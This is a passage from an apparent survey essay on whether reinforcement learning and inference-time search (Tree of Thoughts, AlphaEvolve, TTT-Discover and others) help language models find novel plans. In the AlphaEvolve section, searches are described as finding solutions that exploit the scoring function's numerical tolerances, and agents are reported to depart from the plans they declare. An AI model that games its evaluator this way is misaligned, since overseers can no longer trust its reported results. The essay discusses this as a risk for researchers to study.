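In the central experiment, a program ran both models at every position in the text. If their most likely next tokens matched, it sampled a token from the base model. Otherwise, it used the trained model's most likely token. The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.44 per cent, a recovery of 90.5 per cent (95 per cent interval, 77 to 109).

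Sharpening recovered essentially none of the gain on these problems. Karan and Du's method scored 9.6 per cent on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0 per cent for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely token did about as well. A variant that rewrote only selected parts of the text scored 9.84 per cent on all 120 problems. On the easier MATH-500, sharpening recovered between 18 and 27 per cent of the gain for three pairs of models, while borrowing tokens recovered between 86.5 and 106.6 per cent.

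The sampler may partly explain the failure on AIME. It nearly doubled both the share of answers that ended in repetition and the share that never reached a final answer within the 8,192-token limit. A better way of sampling from the sharpened distribution might recover more.

One AIME problem shows how a small choice can decide an answer. It asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y, both between −100 and 100, that satisfy

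12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two families of solutions, one with 67 members and one with 51. The sum is 118, but both families include x = y = 0, so the correct answer is 117. In the sample answers that Zhang and colleagues print, the base model misses this overlap, while the trained model and the hybrid check for it.

Part of the gain came from the first word of the hybrid's answers, which was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When the researchers made the base model begin with that word but generate the rest unaided, pass@1 rose to 13.23 per cent, a rise equal to 35 per cent of the full gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points. Most of that further gain depended on using the trained model's tokens, because using the base model's own most probable tokens at the points of disagreement added only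 1.5 points.

The effect of the later tokens is harder to describe. The researchers examined 38 correct answers by the hybrid to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the 9,099 changes to the text were ordinary differences in wording, far from the private language that Demski worried about. Only about 2 per cent were words like "Wait". Rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of place lowered pass@1, one to 4.48 per cent and another, which forced the word after an "Alright" opening, to 0.26 per cent. Yet the trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer, so the benefit must depend on where the word comes and what follows it.

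Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model's choice of direction at certain points in the text, which is close to the account of Venhoff and colleagues. The results don't fit the view that training installs a new way of reasoning, because the base model generated 96 per cent of the text and could evidently do the mathematics once the text had turned in a useful direction. They also don't fit the view that training only sharpens the base model. Sharpening favours tokens that the base model already rates as likely, but many of the useful tokens here were ones it rated as less likely than its top choice.

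However, 4 per cent is a larger contribution than it sounds. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model wrote about 250 tokens in each, and the program also needed the trained model to find the places to intervene. In a plan for the factory, 250 tokens would be enough to ask what else in the building can store cold, reject the first tariff and bring in the laundry next door, and the base model could then write the rest.

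The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. With more attempts, this seems to have paid off:

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
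| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage over the base model disappears at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Yet its token choices help the hybrid solve problems that the trained model no longer solves by itself. Mixing whole answers from the two models did not have this effect, and reached only 61.45 per cent at 256 attempts. A trained model's pass@k curve can therefore understate what the model has learned, because training improved its token choices but also made its attempts more alike.

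The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance (the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points). The comparison counts attempts and ignores the extra compute needed to run two models at once. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could never produce. A similar pattern with Qwen3-8B makes it less likely that the result is specific to one model.

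### Agents that act over several turns

Problems like these can be solved without outside information. In agent tasks, a model acts, sees the result and acts again. On these tasks, some trained models keep outperforming their starting models no matter how many attempts both get.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a simple search tool. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of searching. T matters because some questions can't be answered in one round. For example, an agent has to identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. Extra single-search attempts would not help unless the model already knew part of the answer.

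The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had instruction tuning, on 200 questions. They then gave the models 64 attempts of up to five rounds at each of 100 new questions in every category:

| Kind of question | Starting model solved | Trained model solved | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
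| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On questions with dependent searches, the starting model solved slightly more on the first attempt (36.3 per cent against 33.5), but the trained model overtook it when each was allowed about four attempts. This is the reverse of pass@k inversion. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made the model somewhat less reliable but enabled it to solve problems that the starting model could not.

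That is a strong conclusion to draw from six questions. If training had made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The starting model could also have a success rate of more than 4 per cent on a question it failed 64 times. Despite their more dramatic headline, the researchers think training shifted probability towards some of the starting model's existing strategies without adding many new ones. Neither model benefited much from more than two rounds, so the trained one had not learned to search in longer chains but had mostly become better at using what it found.

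In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model produced about 40 different sequences of searches, and the model trained with reinforcement learning produced about 46. A third model, which learned by imitating 200 expert solutions, produced only 15 and solved 73 of the dependent questions, fewer than the starting model. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always reduce variety, and imitation can reduce it more.

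*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that on longer tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning outperformed their earlier versions, even as the number of attempts grew. These tasks included programming over several turns, database queries and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. When the models had only a few turns, much of the lead disappeared, and on some tasks the earlier versions did better.

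To find out why, the researchers put both versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations and compared their next actions. In FrozenLake they could calculate the exact value of every move, and in programming they could run tests on the code. The trained model's action was better in only 42.8 per cent of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8 per cent of the programming ones. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, the trained model acted better in about two thirds of situations. It then finished the programming task in 38.5 per cent of cases, compared with 22.9 per cent for the starting model.

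The model had therefore learned from training to recover from mistakes, but hardly to avoid them. During training on the programming task, the success rate of whole attempts rose while the average quality of single steps fell. This makes sense if the reward depends only on the final result and mistakes are easy to repair. Such training would prepare a model poorly for the bread factory, where a shared grid connection is difficult to undo.

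Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model considered the trained model's behaviour. It gave the trained model's single actions almost the same probability as its own. But over a whole successful attempt, the differences added up to about 228 nats, so the text was about 10⁹⁹ times more probable under the trained model. This accumulation may explain how a model without better single actions can finish tasks that its starting model rarely finishes. The figure overstates the change in strategy because it covers every token the model wrote, including its reasoning and habits of phrasing. For example, the total rises if one model always opens with "Alright" and the other seldom does.

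### Composition, partial credit and longer training

A quantitative improvement can look like a new ability when a problem has several steps, because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70 per cent, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 16.8 per cent.

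The researchers tested this on artificial algebraic systems that could not have appeared in the pretraining data, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five. After training, the models could solve some expressions they had not solved before. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole expression well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, as one would expect from pass@k inversion.

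Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they count a problem as out of reach if 128 attempts all fail. Others could call it sharpening, since a success rate of 0.24 per cent would give about a 91 per cent chance of at least one solution in a thousand attempts. The disagreement is partly about words, but the difference between 0.24 and 16.8 per cent matters to anyone who wants a working plan.

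The same multiplication could make an exotic plan much more likely. Suppose that training on dairies, cold stores and laundries, where each of the slow-dough plan's three unusual steps is useful by itself, raised the probability of each step from 0.001 to 0.3. The probability of the whole ten-step plan would then rise from one in 128 billion to about one in 4,700, even though no training problem involved a bakery. But the algebra test is easier in one important respect, because the expression specifies which operations to perform and in what order, while a planner for the factory also has to recognize that the three steps belong together.

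Rewarding partial progress can also help when no sample in a group earns the full reward and training therefore has nothing to learn from. Clay and colleagues tried to train small models to produce a line from the film *Forrest Gump*. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B produced it in about 0.5 per cent of samples. When only the complete line was rewarded, Clay and colleagues report a rise to 10 per cent in their table but describe the run as a failure in the text. When the reward increased as the output came closer to the line, letter by letter, the model produced the line in nearly 50 per cent of samples.

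Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with the AIME problem about pairs of integers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9 per cent of attempts before training and 10.2 per cent after training with an all-or-nothing reward. When another language model gave partial credit for five intermediate results during training, the success rate rose to 92.2 per cent. They conclude that the limits Yue and colleagues observed come from sparse rewards and are not inherent in reinforcement learning.

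The experiment is better evidence for the point about sparse rewards than for the claim about new behaviour. Repeated sampling could already reach both targets, and the second test measured success on the same problem used for training. In a further version, the researchers first trained the model to suppress the right answer. Even with partial credit, it never produced that answer again, though it did recover some of the intermediate steps. Whoever designed the reward also had to know the solution in advance. A simulator of the factory could give partial credit without knowing it, by rewarding every unit of electricity saved, but it would give none for the steps of the slow-dough plan that lose money at first.

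Longer training may also matter. The best-known argument for this is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, periodically replacing the reference model with the current one to loosen the KL penalty. They report that the trained model solved some problems on which the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Many of the other studies trained for much less time; Wang and colleagues used 100 steps. Du and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind. When they trained for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. The early formatting changes had come much faster, with about 86 per cent of the growth in the relevant features complete within 50 steps.

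### New solutions and unfamiliar methods

After reinforcement learning, a model can solve many more problems without using any method that would surprise a mathematician. Pass@k counts correct answers, and people have already solved every problem in these tests. Even if the trained model scored clearly higher than the base model at k = 256, that would not show whether its solutions were unusual. Few studies have tried to measure how much the solutions differ from those people write.

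*OMEGA* (2025), by Sun, Hu and colleagues, comes closest to testing this question. It examines three ways a model might go beyond its training in mathematics: solving harder versions of familiar problems, combining skills learned separately, and replacing a familiar method with an unconventional one that works better. An example of the third, not taken from the benchmark, is counting the matches in a knockout tournament with 100 players. Most people start adding up the matches in each round, but each match eliminates one player and 99 must be eliminated, so there are 99 matches. Reinforcement learning on Qwen models brought clear gains on harder versions of familiar problems, limited gains on combining skills, and little or no improvement on problems that required a change of method.

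This is some evidence that the training strengthens existing habits more than it weakens them. It also qualifies the result of Wang and colleagues, whose algebra problems left the model no choice about how to combine its skills. But a benchmark needs known answers, so *OMEGA* tests only for unconventional methods that its designers had thought of, and a model that fails to find those could still find others.

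Because the base model is a model of human writing, its predictions give another measure of how strange the trained agent's output is. Zhai and colleagues calculated the base model's perplexity on 200 successful attempts by their trained agent. It was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning, roughly equivalent to choosing among two or three equally likely tokens each time. By this measure, the agent's output was largely predictable from the base model, especially its search queries.

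An average of this kind can miss the steps that matter, though. If 300 tokens of reasoning have a perplexity of 3.08, adding the surprise of three decisions that each had a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity only to about 3.3. The slow-dough plan could therefore pass as ordinary text because most of its words would be ordinary. A better test, which none of the studies described here uses, would extract the decisions from each successful solution, put them in standard wording, and compare their probabilities under the base model with those of the decisions people make on the same problem.

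Most of the models in these studies are also small and open, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The comparisons require sampling a base model thousands of times, and several require its token probabilities or internal activations. Companies rarely give outsiders such access to their strongest systems. Those systems have also had far more reinforcement learning, on a wider range of tasks, and the amount may affect both how much variety a model loses and how many real discoveries it makes.

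## Experiments that add a search procedure while the model is running

A developer can build a search around a trained model without changing its weights. This inference-time search uses extra computation on each problem. The methods differ in how they propose candidates, how they evaluate them and what they keep.

| Method | Where candidates come from | How they are evaluated | What the search keeps |
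|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The model, given the same request each time | A verifier checks finished answers | An answer that passes |
| Tree of Thoughts | The model, one step at a time | Usually the same model rates partial solutions | The few best partial solutions |
| Monte Carlo tree search | The model's ranking of possible moves | A learned estimate of each position's value | Every position examined, with running averages |
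| Evolutionary search | The model, shown earlier solutions | A program scores complete solutions | A varied collection of good solutions |

Repeated sampling is the simplest search procedure. With a perfect verifier, its success rate is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for four models from 2024 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The models solved 39 to 41 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 53 to 61 per cent with 200, a modest gain for 200 times the work. Each attempt also starts from scratch, so it can't build on good ideas from earlier ones.

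### Making 24 with a tree

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built a search that keeps good beginnings. One of their tests was the 24 game, and 4, 9, 10 and 13 make a convenient example. GPT-4 proposes first steps, each of which replaces two of the numbers with one. The program then has GPT-4 rate whether each remaining set can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and keeps the five best sets. These are four of the possible first steps, with the ratings that a perfect evaluator would give:

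| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

Subtracting 4 from 10 turns 4, 4 and 10 into 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. The full solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of the test puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74 per cent with the tree. A fairer comparison gives the chain of thought 100 attempts and counts a puzzle as solved if any of them is right, which raises its score to 49 per cent. The tree cost about 74 cents a puzzle, compared with 47 cents for the 100 attempts. About 60 per cent of the chains made the puzzle unsolvable with their first step, so the tree's advantage comes largely from checking steps and catching mistakes early, as in the slow-dough calculation.

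The 24 game suits the method unusually well. At each step a player chooses two numbers in order and one of four operations, which gives 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 possible sequences. A conventional program can try them all in a moment. The game also lets a model use simple arithmetic to rate a partial solution, which it could not do for a half-finished plan for the bread factory.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, asked whether proposing steps or evaluating them matters more. They replaced one of the two with an artificial component of known accuracy and used open models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters for the other. Larger models were much better at proposing steps. With a strong proposer, Tree of Thoughts solved 33.7 per cent of the Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 3.5 per cent for the simpler methods. The three models performed almost identically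 as evaluators in the same game. Tree of Thoughts often did worse than an ordinary chain of thought on logic puzzles with few choices at each step.

Chen and colleagues found that making a model larger improved its proposals more than its judgements. They conclude that the proposer contributes more to success, which goes further than their results support. Success also rose with the accuracy of the artificial evaluator, so good evaluation was valuable, but the larger models did not provide it. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which tree search beat a simple ranking of finished answers only when the evaluator was at least 90 per cent accurate. Even that may be too low for long plans, because an evaluator with a 90 per cent chance of keeping the right branch at each of ten steps will keep it through all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

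### Search outside and inside a game-playing model

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected branch if the alternatives turn out worse, whereas Tree of Thoughts permanently discards a branch once its rating falls behind. Schultz and colleagues measured how much Monte Carlo tree search improves the play of a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that they had trained only on board games, using evaluations from conventional game engines. The model proposes chess moves, estimates their value and works out the resulting positions, so the search doesn't need a separate program that knows the rules. Even on randomly generated boards unlike those in its training data, the model chose a legal move 99.6 per cent of the time.

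| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The 286-point rating difference between the first and last rows corresponds to winning about 84 per cent of the points in a match. From 250 simulations onwards, each doubling adds about 40 rating points. The ratings are approximate because Schultz and colleagues tied them to a scale for fast games, and their system would be too slow to play at that speed.

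With 100 simulations, the search added 244 points in Connect Four and 171 in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Some of this gain may come from a change in how the program converts the model's output into values. That change alone added 48 points in chess.

In internal search, the same model, after further training, writes out the search tree itself. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how many steps to look ahead, and the model produced a tree of the right shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions. In one example, the model first favoured the wrong move, but after writing out the three leading options one step further, it switched to a capture that was the only winning move. The reasoning models that played four-in-a-row mostly failed to use later moves this way. Training on examples that carry values back up the tree can evidently teach a model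 to do so, at least in a game with dependable evaluations.

With internal search, the model also played better when it wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two steps deep. But the experiments don't establish which kind of search is stronger. Schultz and colleagues stopped the internal-search games once either side had an advantage worth 12 pawns, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The ratings from those games therefore can't be compared directly with the ratings in the table.

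In Monte Carlo tree search, every simulation starts from the first decision, so later decisions get fewer visits and the tree tends to become wide and shallow, which is a weakness for long plans. Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search*, tried to correct this for small transformers they had trained on a conventional solver's plans. Those plans were often longer than necessary, and a model that learns from them overestimates how many steps remain. The overestimate distorts a search that, like A-star, ranks unfinished plans by the steps taken plus the estimated steps remaining.

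Suppose two unfinished plans would each take 20 steps in total, one has taken 2 steps and the other 12, and the model overestimates the number of remaining steps by 50 per cent. The first scores 2 + 1.5 × 18 = 29 and the second 12 + 1.5 × 8 = 24. The search will favour the second for its lower score, although the plans are equally good, and will neglect the early decisions where a change could help most. Gieselmann and colleagues therefore rank plans only against others of the same depth and search each depth in turn. With the same computing budget, their method found the shortest plan for 87.3 per cent of the problems whose optimum was known, compared with 49.8 per cent for Monte Carlo tree search.

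Their method also saves work by considering alternatives only where the model is unsure of its next action. If each step has b options and the model is confident at a fraction γ of steps, the average number of branches per step falls from b to

(1 − γ) · b + γ

If the search branches only where the model is unsure, and the model is confident at 80 per cent of steps, the search follows an average of 2.8 of the ten options at each step. A search ten steps deep would then examine about 46,000 states instead of 11 billion. In a puzzle where the confident choices are usually right, skipping the other options would rarely miss a solution. But this method would be poor at finding exotic plans. A model of consultants' reports would be most confident where all consultants do the same thing, so the search would not branch there and might never consider changing the dough.

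### Searching over ideas

Wang and colleagues concluded that repeated sampling gave disappointing gains because the attempts were too similar. When a model writes 200 programs for the same problem, they tend to be small variations on a few programs.

Whether a program worked depended largely on the idea behind it. GPT-4o-mini wrote five ideas for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs for each idea. Each idea's success rate tended to be near either 0 or 100 per cent. The model could often write the code once it had a correct idea. In another experiment, describing a correct solution to the model in only about ten tokens raised its success rate considerably.

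PlanSearch, the method they built on these findings, looks for varied ideas before it writes any code. The model first lists three to six observations about the problem, such as that binary search might help. A program then forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty combination. For n observations the number of combinations is

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

which is 16 when n is 5. For each combination the model derives new observations, and the program combines these in the same way. Five observations at each stage thus lead to 256 combinations. The model turns each one into a strategy, receives a message that the strategy is wrong, and writes a second. It finally translates each strategy into pseudocode and then into a working program.

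With 200 attempts, PlanSearch raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on LiveCodeBench from 55.6 per cent with repeated sampling to 77.0 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 60.6 to 73.0 per cent. (The paper's abstract compares 77.0 with 60.6 per cent, but the second figure is GPT-4o's.) Wang and colleagues also had a language model judge how much the ideas behind the programs varied, and found that search methods that produced more variety gained more from extra attempts.

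This is good evidence that similar proposals limit a search, but it doesn't show that the search reached ideas people would not have had. The observations in the published example include hash tables, binary search and greedy algorithms, all standard textbook techniques. PlanSearch made the model's attempts more varied, but not necessarily less like human solutions. Combining ordinary observations could still produce an exotic plan. For example, if the factory's assistant listed a slow dough as one observation and frozen stock as a store of cold as another, the program would combine them automatically.

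More recent work treats the same problem as unsolved. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* warns that when a program requests several options in a single answer, models tend to produce a few likely ones, often with less variety than separate samples would have. Possible remedies include penalizing repeated phrases and rejecting suggestions that are too close in meaning to earlier ones. These measures guarantee that the suggestions differ, but not that they are useful.

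In a September 2026 survey, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, make a more general point about errors that all samples share. A standard formula from statistics expresses it. If a program averages n independent ratings of a plan, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance/n

More ratings reduce only the second term. If a model consistently treats frozen bread only as stock awaiting delivery, a thousand ratings of the slow-dough plan will repeat that misjudgement. A second model may not correct it, because separate agents can make the same error.

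### Agents with four candidate plans

The searches that developers build into agents can be very small. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could declare one of four ways of planning, including search. The tasks covered websites, software repairs and a simulated household. In search mode, the model wrote several plans, carried each one out in a fresh copy of the environment, and had a judge choose the best attempt from summaries. The researchers allowed at most four plans, and the models wrote 3.35 on average over 15,598 runs.

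That average reflects the limit as well as the models' preferences, and the study doesn't show how many plans the models would have written without it. But by the best-of-n limit, choosing among four plans makes any one of them at most four times more likely. In one household task, the agent has to heat a tomato and throw it away, and its two candidate plans differ only in whether the tomato is in the fridge or on the countertop.

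Even so, the small search often helped. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time in search mode and 48.0 per cent when it wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time. Some of that gain comes from having several attempts, so Oota and colleagues also ran an agent without a declared plan three times and had the same judge pick the best run. Search mode still did better by 12 to 38 percentage points on the household tasks and by 15 to 23 points on WebArena, one of the two website benchmarks. On software repairs, however, all three models did best when they divided the task into subgoals, and Gemma-4-26B did better that way on the household tasks too.

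Agents that received their own plan as text often failed to follow it. The researchers counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. The share of plans followed ranged from 12.1 per cent for Gemma on software repairs to 67.9 per cent for DeepSeek on WebArena. The models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with more than ten.

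These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed on only 71, and the automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, for example when the tomato is not in the fridge. The result still matters for any study that uses an agent's plan to predict what it will do, because an agent may write an unusual plan and then behave in an ordinary way, or the reverse.

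Oota and colleagues also tested whether a language model could recognize a good plan in advance. A judge scored the written plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3 without seeing the results. The correlation between a plan's score and its success never exceeded 0.18 and was sometimes slightly negative. Most plans scored well, which limits how strong the correlation could be. Even so, choosing the highest-scoring plan in this experiment would have been only a little better than choosing at random. Search mode avoided the need to predict success by trying the plans first, but this requires an environment that can be reset. A factory couldn't test four year-long plans for its bakery this way, because it can't return to the starting point after each one.

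### Evolving programs

Where a computer can score the results, a search can run for thousands of rounds. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system at Google DeepMind that improves computer programs by a form of evolution:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the output.
2. The system selects a parent program from its database, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt.
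3. Gemini models propose changes to the parent's code.
4. The scoring function runs the new program.
5. The database keeps programs that score well or differ usefully from the rest, and the cycle starts again.

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, which works even when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve's method can also be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels take 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10 per cent fewer.

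Nobody had beaten 49 products in this setting for 56 years, so the new method is exotic. An improved version of a numerical search program found its 48 products; the language models did not write them down. People wrote the original program, which already searched for multiplication methods using a standard technique of making small adjustments to reduce an error. AlphaEvolve, itself a search procedure, rewrote how the program chose its starting values, measured its error and made its adjustments. People had also decided how to express the problem so that such a search was possible.

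When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolution and gave the models only the original program each time, the results were worse. This again shows the advantage of keeping partial progress.

In a follow-up, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several. They report that including good expert advice in the prompt almost always led to better results, and that the system tended to get as much as it could out of the advice while keeping its basic idea. This is some evidence that the advice influenced the direction of the search as well as its starting point.

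They also had to guard against solutions that exploited the scoring function, such as by taking advantage of numerical tolerances. Longer searches make this problem worse. Suppose one in a thousand of the factory's candidate plans exploits a mistake in the simulator, such as a cold store that never warms up, and appears to save more than any valid plan could. A search that scores 100 independent candidates has about a 10 per cent chance of finding and choosing such a plan. With 10,000 candidates, it is almost certain to do so. A thorough search is therefore likely to choose a flawed plan even if the evaluator is accurate for nearly every plan.

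Ordinary errors also grow with selection, though less dramatically. If the plans' true savings and the simulator's errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 per cent of the electricity bill, the best-looking of 100 plans will seem to save about 10.6 percentage points more than the average plan but will really save about 5.3 points more. For the best-looking of 10,000, the figures are about 16.3 and 8.2. The extra search is still worthwhile here, but the gap between apparent and real savings widens.

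### Learning during the attempt

AlphaEvolve stores its progress in a database and leaves the language models unchanged. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which starts many new attempts from good earlier solutions. The system also updates the model's weights by reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks a high average reward, but someone looking for a discovery needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore uses an objective that gives extra weight to the highest rewards. In simplified form it is

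(1/β) · log(the average of exp(β · reward))

If one model always earns a reward of 0.5, and another earns 0.1 in 99 attempts out of 100 and 1.0 in the other, their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.109, so ordinary training would favour the first. With β = 20, the new objective scores them 0.5 and 0.77, and so favours the second. This gives rare successes more weight in training, but the model still has to produce them first.

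TTT-Discover improved a bound on a problem of Paul Erdős. The problem is to divide the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size so that no difference occurs too often between them. For each possible difference, we count the pairs, with one number from each group, that have that difference, and we want the largest of these counts to be as small as possible. For large n, the best achievable value is a constant times n, and any construction gives an upper limit on that constant. The best human construction gave 0.380927, AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The total improvement is about one part in 7,500. The advance is real but small, and it follows the approach specialists had already taken, which was to look for better constructions of this kind.

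Another of TTT-Discover's tasks was a competition to write fast programs for graphics processors. On one type of processor, its program ran about twice as fast as the best human entry. The organizers who reviewed it gave the clearest expert opinion on how unusual such solutions are. They thought its strategy was similar to that of the best human programs but better executed, so a system can beat every human competitor with a plan that experts find familiar.

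TTT-Discover reports a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, which would be trivial compared with a factory's electricity bill. The greater obstacle is that the method needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. AlphaEvolve also depends on an automatic evaluation, and Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design a good value function for general conversation. An engineer could write a simulator for the compressors and the cold store, but it would not show whether customers would like the new bread or whether the laundry would agree to run its dryers at night.

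## What frontier systems have produced in research and in agent work

A result can be new even if people would have taken the same route to it, as with TTT-Discover's program for graphics processors. An impressive result counts as evidence of exotic planning only if experts say they would not have tried the route. Solving even a century-old open problem with standard tools does not qualify. If an assistant halved the bread factory's electricity bill with better motors and a new tariff, consultants would admire the saving but recognize the plan. Getting the same saving from slow dough would count as exotic, because consultants would say that nobody in their trade would have started there.

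Experts' first reactions can mislead. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a small change to existing methods, which everybody had missed, may solve even a famously difficult problem, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. An approach can also surprise specialists just because it comes from a neighboring field. Bakers know about slow dough, so a model trained on the writing of both bakers and energy consultants might assign the plan a higher probability than either group would.

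### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Most of AI's best-known results in mathematics come from AI companies, which disclose little about how they got them. The research organization Epoch AI therefore built a test that anyone can inspect, which it introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model works alone, with programming tools, subagents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

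A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. After Epoch AI gave it more attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra had solved five at least once. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Distinct arguments, on a first reading |
|---|---|---|
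| How dense a set can be if all its subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Whether nearly two-colourable infinite graphs can need infinitely many colours | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| How many primes divide the sums of pairs from a set | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| The Erdős–Sós conjecture on trees in graphs | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Which growth rates are possible for graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Because the conjectures were open, Astra could not have recalled finished solutions. But Bloom reports that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques, which would not meet the expert-surprise standard. He expected solutions to these 68 conjectures to contain important new ideas "with high probability".

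The repeated successes are evidence about how varied a model's ideas can be. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes dividing the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers is at least a constant times log n. Astra's three arguments used elementary methods to replace log n with n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). The programming attempts that PlanSearch was designed to improve tended to repeat a few ideas, whereas here one model found several approaches to the same problem. However, Bloom's classification is provisional, and all three arguments could be of a kind that number theorists would try.

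### Counting instead of fitting

Specialists have commented most on the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from the 1960s. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 connections contains every tree with k points, if n is at least k. For example, 151 connections among 100 points should be enough to guarantee every tree with five points.

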